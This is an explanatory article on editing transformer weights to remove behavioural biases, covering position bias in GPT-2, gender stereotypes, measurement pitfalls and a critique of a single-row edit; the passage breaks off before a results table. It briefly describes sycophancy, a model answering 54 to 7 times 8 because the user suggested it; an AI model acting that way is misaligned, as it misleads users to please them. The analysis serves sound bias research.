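# Editing a transformer's weights to correct a behavioural bias, and whether the fix carries over to other models

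## What it means to edit a bias out of a transformer's weights

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Training can also leave a model with a behavioural bias, a systematic tendency in its outputs that the content of the input does not justify. Editing the bias out means making a direct, lasting change to selected weights, with the aim of removing the tendency and leaving the rest of the model's behaviour as it was. Most language models in use are transformers, which are built from a stack of similar layers, and the editing methods depend on how those layers work.

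GPT-2, a family of four transformers that OpenAI released in 2019, provides a simple example of a behavioural bias. GPT-2 can usually complete the sentence "Afterwards Lisa and Rachel went to the garden, and Lisa gave a bone to" with "Rachel". In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) turned sentences like this into multiple-choice questions. The prompt gives the question, lists Lisa as option A and Rachel as option B, and ends with "Answer:". The correct answer is now "B", but GPT-2 tends to produce "A". Li and Gao call this anchored bias, a tendency to answer "A" whichever option is correct.

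### How the letter "A" comes out

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. "A" with a space in front and "A" without one are separate tokens, so anyone who wants to make one of them less likely has to target the right one.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the family. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each contains an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer"). One layer updates the stream like this:

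x′ = x + attention + MLP

In GPT-2, the MLP takes its input after attention has added its output. Some other models, such as GPT-J, compute both from the same x, but the sum has the same form. Because layers only add, an unwanted push towards "A" from one layer stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head uses two pairs of matrices. The query and key matrices set how much attention each position gives to itself and to each earlier position, as shares that add up to one. The value and output matrices determine what information the head copies from those positions into the stream. In the Lisa and Rachel question, the colon after "Answer" is the position that matters, because the model predicts the next token from the stream there. If a head at that position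 gives most of its attention to the letter A and copies the letter's identity across, it will push the prediction towards "A".

The MLP works on each position by itself. Its output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = Σₙ cₙvₙ, where cₙ = f(x · kₙ)

Here x is the stream vector that the MLP receives and kₙ is the key vector of neuron n. The function f keeps positive values roughly as they are and shrinks negative ones to zero or close to it. The result cₙ is the neuron's activation, which is how strongly it fires on this input. The value vector vₙ is one row of the MLP's output matrix, and the layer adds it to the stream in proportion to cₙ. (Some papers transpose the matrix, so the value vectors are its columns.) GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so it has 36,864 value vectors.

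Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave this formula the interpretation that most later editing work builds on. A key vector responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the matching value vector favours tokens that tend to follow that pattern. One example is a key that responds to text describing a period of time and ending in "a", paired with a value that favours "while". Many such memories can be active at once, since the formula doesn't require the activations to sum to a fixed total. These keys and values are unrelated to the key and value matrices in attention.

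After the last layer the model scores every token in the vocabulary. Each token has an unembedding vector u, and the dot product of u with the final stream vector is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, and only the differences between logits affect the result. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used this to work out what a single neuron does to a single token. Neuron n adds

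cₙ (u_A · vₙ)

to the logit of "A", and so multiplies the token's unnormalised probability by the exponential of that amount. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt. The activation cₙ changes from prompt to prompt.

As an invented example, if a neuron fires at 3, and its value vector has a dot product of 2 with the unembedding vector of "A" and 0.5 with that of "B", it adds 6 to the logit of "A" and 1.5 to that of "B". The gap of 4.5 multiplies the odds of "A" over "B" by about 90. This calculation is only approximate in a real model, because GPT-2 rescales the stream before unembedding it (layer normalisation), and because later layers take the altered stream as input and may change their outputs in response. A bias could be stored in the weights in this way. If a neuron fires on anything laid out like a quiz, and its value vector points towards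 "A", every quiz gets the same push regardless of the question. Li and Gao propose rewriting such a value vector in GPT-2.

### What counts as a behavioural bias

Anchored bias is a form of position bias, in which an option's place in the list affects the model's answer. If someone shuffles the options, the model should choose the same content under its new letter, but a model with position bias often fails to. GPT-2 is not the only model with this problem. In *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, Jiao, Huang and Zhang note that several studies have demonstrated position bias in large language models. They prefer to exploit the bias rather than remove it, because they observed that some orderings improve performance.

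A social stereotype shows up in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences. In *BIASEDIT*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" with "Girls tend to be more determined than boys". A stereotyped model assigns the first sentence a higher probability. Nothing else in the sentence supports either word, so Xu and colleagues want the two probabilities to be equal.

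The third bias is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If a user asks for 7 times 8 and adds that he thinks it is 54, a sycophantic model answers 54 instead of 56. Sycophancy is harder to distinguish from correct behaviour than the other two biases, because what a user believes is sometimes good evidence. Someone who mentions that her office moved last month is probably right. An edit that made a model disregard its users altogether would introduce a new fault, because the model would ignore this evidence too.

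None of these is related to the parameters that programmers call biases, which are constants that a network adds at fixed points in its calculation. Li and Gao leave them out of their formulas for simplicity, as many papers do. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes them, giving the full MLP as f(xW_K + b_K)W_V + b_V. Here b_K shifts the point at which each neuron starts to fire, and b_V is a fixed vector that the layer adds to the stream at every position. A search for "bias" in a model's saved file will find these vectors, but setting them to zero is not a way to make the model fair. They could in principle contribute to a behavioural bias, since b_V pushes "A" up or down by the same amount on every input, but so could any other parameter.

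### What each kind of fix leaves in the saved model

Editing the weights is one of several ways to correct a bias. The most obvious difference between them is what remains on disk afterwards.

| Kind of fix | What it changes | What the saved model contains |
|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | Chosen parameters, by a calculated or learned amount | The same architecture, with new numbers in the edited places |
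| Run-time intervention | Activations, while the model processes an input | The original weights; the fix is separate code that has to run every time |
| Output calibration | The probabilities, once the model has computed them | The original weights; the fix is a correction applied outside the model |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Many or all parameters, by further training on examples | New numbers almost everywhere, with no indication of which ones matter to the bias |

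Xu and colleagues argue for changing a model's parameters because it otherwise remains biased inside and can't be passed on as an unbiased model ready for use. This is a fair point about distribution, since a developer who releases the weights can't make other people run the corrective code. But the edit is permanent, so it also applies to every input, including those where the original behaviour was fine.

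Programmers usually carry out run-time interventions with hooks, pieces of code that intercept an activation and replace it. Swapping attention weights between two positions, which Li and Gao also try, is a run-time intervention despite the name, because a head computes its attention weights afresh for each input and they are not stored in the saved file. Some run-time interventions have an exact equivalent in the model's stored weights. Doubling a neuron's activation has the same effect as doubling its value vector, because the layer multiplies the two together, and adding a constant vector to the MLP's output at every position is the same as adding it to b_V. An intervention that depends on knowing something about the particular prompt, such as which option is correct, has no such equivalent.

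Output calibration adjusts a model's predictions without changing its internals. Li and Gao mention PriDe, which does this for multiple-choice questions during inference. If a model leans towards "A", calibration can subtract roughly the average size of that lean before choosing the answer. This works when there is a known list of answers, but it helps little with bias in free text.

The line between weight edits and fine-tuning is less sharp than the table suggests, since both produce altered weights. They differ in how the change is chosen. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on many examples (for gender bias, often sentences with "he" and "she" exchanged) and adjusts whichever weights reduce the error. A weight edit starts with choosing which parameters to change. BiasEdit, the method of Xu and colleagues, has features of both, because it trains small auxiliary networks to produce a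 change to a few chosen matrices. The distinction doesn't arise for other systems, which store extra parameters alongside the unchanged originals.

### From single facts to tendencies

The best-known editing methods came out of work on facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), begins by scrambling the subject's name inside the model so that the right answer disappears, then restores one internal state at a time to find which ones bring it back. That search led them to MLPs in the middle layers. ROME treats the output matrix W of one such MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k\* is the pattern of neuron activations at the end of the words "Space Needle", a whole pattern this time where Geva and colleagues meant the input vector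 of one neuron. The value v\* is an MLP output, which ROME finds by optimisation, that makes the model answer "Paris". The edit is then the change to W that turns k\* into v\* exactly and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v\* and what W currently returns for k\*. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning one column vector times one row vector, so it can alter every row of W at once. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this structure to identify the edited layer. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and uses a least-squares compromise between old and new associations. It edits the layers in order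 and recomputes the activations after each edit, because each edit changes the input to all later layers.

A bias fits this scheme badly because a fact has a subject to supply the key and one new answer to supply the value, whereas a bias is a pattern across many inputs that may share only a layout or a grammatical form. Often there is also no single new answer to write in. Xu and colleagues point out that a knowledge edit has to raise the probability of one statement or lower that of another, while removing a stereotype requires lowering one version and raising the other together. They consider this much more challenging. The goal is a balance, and an edit that pushes too hard produces the opposite stereotype. With anchored bias, the right letter changes from question to question. In the MEMIT work, a fact edit must also be specific, so an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player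 must leave Kobe Bryant's sport unchanged. The corresponding test for anchored bias is a question whose right answer is "A", which a model that has learned to avoid the letter will get wrong.

### What it means for a fix to carry over

In research on editing facts, the claim that an edit "generalises" is usually about a single model. MEMIT tests generalisation by checking whether the edited model also gives the new answer to a rephrased question. A claim that a fix generalises to other models can refer to any of three procedures, and papers often don't specify which.

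Copying an edit means adding the same weight change to another model. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) writes an edited model's parameters as θ′ = θ + Δθ, and copying would add that same Δθ to a different θ. This is often impossible because the models' weights differ in size. For example, a value vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small and 1,024 in GPT-2 Medium. Even when the sizes match, nothing makes two models trained from different random starting weights use the same neuron for the same function, so row 1,853 of a weight matrix in one has no particular relation to row 1,853 in the other. Copying is most likely to work between closely related models, such as a model and a lightly fine-tuned version of it.

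A recipe is the full procedure for locating and editing a bias, including its layer choices, strengths and thresholds. Re-running it means applying it to another model with all these settings fixed in advance. A setting can be a rule instead of a number. "Edit layer 9" means something different in a 12-layer model and a 48-layer model, but "edit the layer whose MLP adds most to A's lead over the right answer" applies to both. The rule may select a different layer in each model, and this still counts as re-running the recipe as long as nobody adjusts the recipe after looking at the results.

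Re-tuning a recipe means choosing new settings for the new model and repeating the procedure with them. This requires examples of the bias in that model and a way to compare settings. It also makes success easier to achieve by luck, since with enough layers and strengths to try, one combination may happen to do well on a given set of questions. The result is therefore stronger evidence if the final test uses questions that were not used to choose the settings.

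Much of what the literature presents as transfer is of this last kind. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, which is not a transformer, and tries the update on several of its matrices, so where to edit had to be chosen again. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies MEMIT to models that fill in masked positions instead of writing from left to right, and changes how the method scores the desired answer. For biases, Xu and colleagues describe BiasEdit as "model-agnostic" and applicable to any open-source language model. Their main comparison reports the best result for each of four models among several choices of which layers to edit. This is evidence about a method re-tuned for each model, and it leaves open whether one set of choices, fixed beforehand, would work for a fifth.

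## Measuring the bias so that an edit can be judged

Researchers judge whether a weight edit removed a bias by measuring the bias before and after the edit. Carelessly chosen test questions can give a useless edit a perfect score on position bias. Standard scores for stereotypes often conflict for the same model.

### Position bias

The simplest measure is how often the model picks each letter. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng et al., 2023) used 1,000 questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, balanced so that each of the four letters was correct 250 times. Meta's open model LLaMA-30B answered A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%.

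This count is misleading when the right answers are unevenly spread. If A is right in 40% of the questions, a perfect model answers A 40% of the time and looks biased. The 2023 study therefore computes the model's accuracy on the questions whose right answer is A, then does the same for B, C and D. The standard deviation of these four accuracies (RStd) is zero when the model does equally well at every position. A cruder test moves every right answer to the same letter. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% with every right answer at A, and 41.2% with every right answer at D.

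To find out whether a model keeps the same answer to a particular question, the tester has to reorder the options. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, ran each four-option question in all 24 possible orders and recorded the content of the option the model chose, regardless of its letter. Consistency is the share of the 24 orders in which the model makes its most common choice. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later Meta model, averaged 82.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 40.0% on the much harder GPQA. A model that always says A gets 25%, because each option is at A in six of the 24 orders, and this is the lowest possible score. A model can also be consistently wrong, so the tester should also check how often its most common choice is correct. Llama's was correct on 78.9% of ARC-Challenge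 questions and 27.2% of GPQA questions.

In an ordinary multiple-choice test, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first option. The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues separates them by removing the letters and asking GPT-3.5-turbo to write out its chosen option. This reduced RStd on MMLU from 5.5 to 1.0. When the letters were kept but shuffled, so that B could label an option in any position, RStd hardly changed (5.1). GPT-3.5-turbo's bias therefore came mostly from the letters, but LLaMA-30B still had a pronounced preference for certain positions without them.

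This matters for an edit aimed at the token "A", which could suppress the letter and leave a preference for the first option untouched. Relabelling the options is an easy check. *Option Symbol Matters* (Yang, Jian and Li, 2025) found that changing only the option symbols, from A/B/C/D to symbols such as i/ii/iii/iv, can shift accuracy by about 10%. The rest of the prompt has to stay fixed between the two measurements, because LLaMA-30B avoided C with no worked examples in its prompt and favoured C with five.

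### When the test set produces the improvement

On 100 four-option questions with 25 right answers at each letter, a model that always outputs A scores 25%. Without the 25 questions whose answer is A, it scores 0%. If an edit makes it always output B, it scores 33% on the remaining 75 questions, though its answers still don't depend on their content. On a set where B is always right, the edited model scores 100%.

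| Test set | Always "A" (before the edit) | Always "B" (after the edit) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 25 right answers per letter | 25% | 25% |
| The 75 questions whose answer is not A | 0% | 33% |
| A set where B is always right | 0% | 100% |

Only the first row correctly shows that the edit achieved nothing. The breakdown by position also shows this. Before the edit, the model answers all the A questions correctly and none of the others, and afterwards it answers all the B questions correctly and none of the others. RStd is about 43 points both times.

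Li and Gao's GPT-2 study used five test sets of this kind. Three are based on artificial tasks that other researchers had devised, and in Li and Gao's versions the right answer is never A. The other two come from the widely used benchmarks ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, from which they kept only questions whose answer was not A. They did this to avoid confusing a biased "A" with a correct one, which makes sense when searching for the neurons responsible. They then kept only the questions that the unedited model had answered with A. Its accuracy on those questions is therefore 0%, and an edit can't lower it. The test sets don't detect any loss of accuracy on questions that the model used to get right, including all those whose answer is A.

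In the two-option set (the Lisa and Rachel questions), B is always right, so a model that always answers B would score 100%. The four-option and five-option sets are harder to pass by accident. If the correct answers are spread about evenly over the letters other than A, a model that always chooses one of those letters would get roughly a third of the questions right with four options and a quarter with five. A much higher score must have some other cause.

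Filtering by the model's own answers also makes the sets small and different for each model. GPT-2 Large answered A on all 1,000 of the two-option questions and GPT-2 Small on only 455, so their scores come from different questions. On a set of 200 logic puzzles, GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, answered A just 34 times. Li and Gao list 31 of these for finding and fixing the bias and 3 for evaluation. Three questions can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, yet their appendix reports 92.3% and 84.6% for this case, which would fit 12 and 11 right out of 13, so it is unclear how many questions they used. Even three right out of three would be weak evidence, because a model with a true accuracy of 40% would get all three right about one time in sixteen.

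### Scores for stereotypes

Many debiasing papers take their test sentences from StereoSet, which Nadeem and colleagues published in 2021. Each item contains a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and a meaningless version of a sentence. In one item, for example, the three versions describe girls as more "soft", more "determined" or more "fish" than boys. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotyped version a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one, and 50 counts as unbiased. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives a meaningful version a higher probability than the meaningless one, and 100 is best.

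A model that assigns probabilities at random gets a perfect SS, so StereoSet also combines the two scores into one, called ICAT:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, measured an LMS of 95.5 and an SS of 71.9 for LLaMA 7B on the gender items. ICAT uses the smaller of SS and 100 − SS, which is 28.1 here, so the score is 95.5 × 28.1 / 50 = 53.7. This is barely above the random model's 50, which follows from an LMS and SS of 50 each, while a perfect model would score 100.

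ICAT can rise while the model gets worse at language. When Limisiewicz and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for comparison, LMS fell to 89.0 and SS to 62.9, but ICAT rose to 66.0. ICAT is also the same for an SS of 46 as for an SS of 54, given the same LMS. With BiasEdit, Xu and colleagues took the gender SS of the open model Mistral-7B from 70.2 to 46.2, slightly past the balance point of 50. Only SS shows the direction of the remaining bias, so a results table should include LMS and SS alongside ICAT.

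WinoBias measures bias by having a model work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse notified the patient that his shift would be ending in an hour", "his" must mean the nurse, against the stereotype. The bias measure is the accuracy on sentences that fit the stereotype minus the accuracy on sentences that contradict it. LLaMA 7B was right 59.1% of the time overall, with a gap of 40.3 points. If the two halves are equal in size, it was right on about 79% of the sentences that fit the stereotype and 39% of those that contradict it. The gap between sentences with male and female pronouns was only 3.0 points, so the larger gap does not simply come from the model being worse with one pronoun. Overall accuracy has to be reported with the bias measure, because a model that guesses at random has no gap either. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026)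 explains that syntax alone is enough to resolve some WinoBias sentences (Type 2), so a model with a gap on those is going against the evidence in the sentence.

Some links between words and gender are legitimate. A model should expect "she" after a sentence about an actress, but not after one about a nurse. Limisiewicz and colleagues separate the two with a regression over a list of professions. Each profession has two human ratings between −1 (female) and 1 (male). One, x_f, is for gender that is part of the word's meaning, and the other, x_s, is for stereotype. "Lifeguard" has 0 and 0.6. They prompt the model with a sentence about the profession, take the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she" as y, and fit

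y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

The coefficient a_s measures how strongly stereotypes move the prediction, a_f measures how strongly meaning does, and b is a general lean towards "he". For LLaMA 7B they are 0.235, 0.320 and 0.072. The fitted value for "lifeguard" is 0.235 × 0.6 + 0.072 = 0.213, so "he" should be about 21 percentage points more probable than "she". The fit explains only about half of the variation between prompts, so the fitted value for an individual profession can be far from the measured one.

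A good edit would bring a_s and b to zero and leave a_f unchanged. DAMA, the weight edit that Limisiewicz and colleagues propose, brought a_s down to −0.005 in LLaMA 7B, but a_f also fell, from 0.320 to 0.038. The edited model had lost most of the legitimate signal, a loss that could not have been detected from SS or the WinoBias gap.

### Two ways to reach an SS of 50

SS counts how often a model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely, but not by how much. If a model finds both versions almost equally likely in each of 100 sentence pairs, and the tiny differences go each way about half the time, its SS is near 50. A second model makes the stereotyped version a thousand times more likely in the 50 pairs about women and the anti-stereotyped version a thousand times more likely in the 50 pairs about men. Its SS is also 50, although it is heavily biased on every pair. SS can also overstate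 bias, since a model that very slightly prefers the stereotyped version in every pair has an SS of 100.

An edit that overcorrects for some groups and undercorrects for others would produce the second model. A tester can tell the two models apart by computing d = log P(stereotyped) − log P(anti-stereotyped) for each pair and reporting the average absolute value of d, which is close to zero for the first model and 6.9 for the second. It is also useful to report SS separately for each category. In *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), one small model scored about 72 overall on CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine types of bias, but its category scores ranged from 54 to 83.

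Chance also affects the score. Limisiewicz and colleagues count 765 gender items in StereoSet, and a model with no preference on any of them would score between about 46.5 and 53.5 in 95% of cases.

### The measures often disagree

DAMA's results on LLaMA 7B show that estimates of how much bias a single edit removed can vary widely with the measure used. The regression coefficient for stereotypes fell practically to zero. The WinoBias gap shrank by about a fifth, from 40.3 to 31.5 points, and SS fell from 71.9 to 69.3, about an eighth of the way to the unbiased score of 50.

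Similar benchmarks don't agree much better. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, scored a group of models on the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which both compare a stereotyped sentence with an altered one. The rank correlation was 0.325, too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.174). Cleaning both sets by hand raised it to 0.447. One StereoSet item filed under gender, for example, was about a young or an old grandfather, and a CrowS-Pairs item compared women with house burglars. StereoSet also had mostly personality traits, while CrowS-Pairs had mostly behaviour. Balancing the sets raised the correlation to 0.667, so part of the disagreement comes from their covering different stereotypes. All the models were encoders such as BERT, which process a whole sentence at once, and the figures may differ for models like GPT-2 that predict the next word.

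The gap between what a model associates and what it does is wider. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight recent models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the upper class. When the models had to guess a person's schooling from the surname alone, seven of the eight clearly linked the upper-class names to prestige. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave them 62 more points out of 100 than common names. The models then scored otherwise identical candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, and the surname made almost no difference for most of them, including Gemini. The correlation between the two effects was 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few to estimate it well, so a real link remains possible. But Abdullah X reports that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure across hundreds of trained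 models in 2021 and also found no reliable correlation. An edit that improves SS may therefore leave decisions unchanged.

In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues listed 22 common pitfalls in benchmarks such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. *GRADIEND* (2025) repeats their charge that CrowS-Pairs contains spurious correlations and flawed assumptions about social categories. But *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) considers CrowS-Pairs a sound probe, provided that users allow for artefacts in the additional metrics they run on it, which vary by category. Researchers still use both sets, partly out of habit, and *RobustDebias* (2026) cites their popularity as its reason for using them. BMNE, the cleaned version from Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, is a better choice for gender. It has 410 items and covers no other category.

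### Cheap rivals for an edit

An edit for position bias should also be compared with methods that leave the weights alone. The obvious one is to ask each question several times with the options in different orders and average the probability of each option's content. Running all 24 orders of a four-option question takes a lot of compute, but four cyclic orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) are enough to put every option at every letter once.

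PriDe, which the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues introduced, is cheaper still. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content at that letter)

The prior is the model's fixed bias towards each letter. To estimate it, PriDe runs a small sample of the questions, say 5%, in all four cyclic orders and averages the log probability of each letter over the four runs. Each option appears once at each letter, so the options' contents add the same amount to every letter's average, and any remaining difference comes from the prior. PriDe then averages the priors over the sample, runs each of the other questions once, and divides the probability of each letter by its prior. This takes about 1.15 runs per question and doesn't need an answer key.

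Suppose the prior is 0.55 for A and 0.15 for each other letter, and the model gives A 0.50, B 0.30, and C and D 0.10 each. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.91 for A, 2.0 for B, and 0.67 for C and D, so the answer changes from A to B. Calibration can't identify the right answer if the model gives every question the same probabilities, because they then equal the prior and dividing leaves a four-way tie.

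PriDe doesn't always help. In the 2026 tests by Zheng and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge from 73.0% to 79.1%, but consistency rose only from 82.5% to 83.0%. On JudgeBench, where the model picks the better of two answers, consistency dropped from 34.8% to 16.2%.

Li and Gao tried giving GPT-2 one or two worked examples as an alternative to their edit, but they didn't compare the edit with PriDe or order-averaging. If GPT-2 scores no better than chance even after averaging over orders, the bias was not hiding correct answers, and a high score after the edit must come from something other than removing the bias.

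### A protocol

1. Split the items before touching the model. Use one part to locate the bias, one to choose settings and one for the final test, and don't filter the final test by what the unedited model answered. For stereotypes, keep the words apart too. Xu and colleagues made sure that none of the words filling the blanks in their test sentences had appeared in training.

2. Put the right answer at every position by running each question in all its cyclic orders. Report accuracy at each position, the share of answers per letter and consistency, before and after the edit.

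3. Repeat the whole edit with several random seeds. Limisiewicz and colleagues ran DAMA five times on LLaMA 7B, and SS had a standard deviation of 0.8, so the drop of 2.6 points is probably real. They give no such figure for the three larger models. If a method involves no randomness, vary the sample of prompts it uses to locate the bias.

4. Use two bias measures that share neither their items nor their way of scoring. SS and LMS could go with the WinoBias gap, or with decisions about candidates who differ only in name. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs together don't meet this condition, since both compare the probabilities of paired sentences.

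5. For multiple-choice questions, run order-averaging or PriDe on the unedited model with the same test items. An edit that only matches them may still be worth having if the weights have to work without extra code, but a claim that the edit brought out better answers needs a higher score than theirs.

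## Rewriting one row of an MLP layer

Li and Gao report that changing a single value vector, 768 of about 124 million parameters, raises GPT-2 Small's accuracy from 0% to 100% on questions it had answered with "A". They described the edit in a 2024 preprint and published a revised version in the Findings of the ACL in 2025. Their method for finding the vector is reasonable, but the formula they use to rewrite it includes the letter of the correct answer.

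### Finding the row

The search uses the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. Normally only the final stream vector goes through the last layer normalisation and the unembedding. The logit lens applies the same two steps to an earlier vector, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. This vector can be the stream halfway up the model, the output of one MLP, or a single value vector multiplied by its neuron's activation.

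One of Li and Gao's questions describes three books on a shelf, and the right answer is B. GPT-2 Small gives "A" a logit of 16.28 and a probability of 17.1%. "B" has a logit of 13.34 and a probability of 0.9%, which puts it around twentieth place, behind "The" (8.8%), "On" and "I". To find out where the lead of "A" comes from, Li and Gao take the output of each layer's MLP at the last token of the prompt, the colon, and compute

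lens logit of "A" − lens logit of the right letter

A positive number means the MLP favours "A". In GPT-2 Small, layer 9 (the tenth of 12 layers, since numbering starts at 0) stands out because the difference is above 4 in 99.7% of cases, compared with 89.5% in layer 7 and 76.5% in layer 8. It is above 4 in only 3.5% of cases in layer 10 and never in layer 11.

Li and Gao note that the last one or two layers add more to the right letter than to "A", though too little to cancel the lead "A" has built up in earlier layers. This doesn't necessarily mean that those layers identify the right answer, because the calculation compares "A" only with the right letter. A layer that lowered "A" and raised every other letter would give the same result.

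The next step is to pick out neurons within layer 9. Li and Gao rank them by a contribution score from the 2022 paper by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues:

contribution = |c| × ‖v‖

Here c is the neuron's activation at the colon and v is its value vector, as before (Li and Gao write k for the activation). The score is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. A long vector may promote an unrelated token such as "the", or no recognisable token, so Li and Gao apply the logit lens to the ten highest-scoring neurons and keep those whose logit for "A" exceeds the logit for the right letter by more than 4.

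The second test measures only the direction of a neuron's output. Layer normalisation rescales its input to a standard size, so a neuron firing at 0.1 and the same neuron firing at 5 get practically the same lens logits. A difference of 4 in this test therefore doesn't correspond to 4 logits in the model's real output, where one neuron contributes only a small part of a much longer vector. Li and Gao don't explain why they chose ten neurons or a threshold of 4. The search could also miss a bias spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which contributes enough to rank in the top ten.

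The paper lists three rows of layer 9's output matrix in GPT-2 Small and gives the percentage of times each passed the test across the five sets of questions.

| Row | Passed the test | Ten tokens the row promotes most |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 100% | The, This, A, There, It, In, We, If, When, An |
| 2859 | 61.8% | A, In, The, opening bracket, line break, hyphen, double quotation mark, To, No, single quotation mark |
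| 788 | 50.0% | and, in, to, or, a, at, the, ellipsis, that, double quotation mark |

Nearly all the tokens in the list for row 1853 are words that begin English sentences, which suggests that the row helps to start a sentence and that "A" is listed because it is the indefinite article. GPT-2 uses the same token for the article and the option letter, so after "Answer:" such a row would raise "A" without raising "B", "C" or "D", which don't start many sentences. The other leading candidates in the bookshelf question ("The", "On", "I") also fit this explanation. Li and Gao conclude instead that such rows store the bias as knowledge, but their questions always label the first option A, so their results can't separate a preference for the article from a preference for the letter or for the first position.

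### The edit and its direct effect

The update rule comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues, whose *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022) dealt with neurons tied to particular facts. To change a fact, one subtracts the vector of the old answer from the neuron's value vector and adds the vector of the new answer. Li and Gao apply this to option letters:

v′ = v − λ₁u_A + λ₂u_right

Here u_A and u_right are the unembedding vectors of "A" and of the right letter (W[A] and so on in Li and Gao's notation), with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 8. Unlike a corrected fact, the right letter changes from question to question.

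Leaving normalisation aside, the row adds c(u · v) to a token's logit. If the right letter is B, the edit therefore changes the logit of any token t by

c(λ₂ u_t·u_B − λ₁ u_t·u_A)

Taking this change for "B" and subtracting the same change for "A" gives the gain of B over A:

c(λ₂‖u_B‖² + λ₁‖u_A‖² − (λ₁ + λ₂) u_A·u_B)

To take invented round numbers, suppose that each letter's unembedding vector has a squared length of 10, that any two of these vectors have a dot product of 6, and that the neuron fires at 0.2. The bracket is then 80 + 10 − 54 = 36, so B gains 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 on A, which would be more than enough to reverse the gap of 2.94 in the bookshelf question.

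The edit installs a preference for "B", and nothing in its formula makes the model take more account of the question. The edit raises the logit of "B" by 14.8, "C" by 8.4 and "A" by 7.6. The logit of "A" rises because its vector resembles that of "B", and the edit adds eight times as much of the "B" vector as it removes of the "A" vector. "C" gains only 0.8 on "A", and "B" gains 6.4 on "C", so if someone saved the edited model and gave it a question whose answer is C, the edit would push it towards B.

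In this example, subtracting "A" accounts for only one ninth of B's gain. With equal lengths and equal dot products, the expression simplifies to c(λ₁ + λ₂)(10 − 6), where λ₁ is 1 and λ₁ + λ₂ is 9.

Normalisation may make the real gains much smaller, though B should still gain far more than C. Layers 10 and 11 may also increase or reduce the effect.

The activation can be slightly negative because GPT-2 uses the GELU activation function, which dips to about −0.17 before returning to zero for strongly negative inputs. At −0.17, the same edit would lower B by about 6.1 relative to A. The edit is therefore safe only on prompts where the neuron's activation is positive, and raising λ₂ makes the reversed cases worse. Row 1853 favours "A", so its activation must have been positive on the questions that led Li and Gao to select it, but it may not be on other prompts.

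After the edit, the ten tokens that row 1853 promotes most are " B", "B", " b", " C", " D", " P", " L", " R", " H" and " F" (leading spaces are part of the tokens). None of the original ten remains. The other capitals appear because letters have similar unembedding vectors, as in the worked example. The addition has practically overwritten the row, including whatever it did for the beginnings of sentences, so side effects on ordinary text are likely.

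### Accuracy on GPT-2 Small

Li and Gao used 90% of the questions in each set to find and test the edit and kept 10% for evaluation. The table gives accuracies on the 90%. The "years" questions ask for a valid end date in sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 is right. Before the edit, accuracy is 0% in every set because of how Li and Gao filtered the questions.

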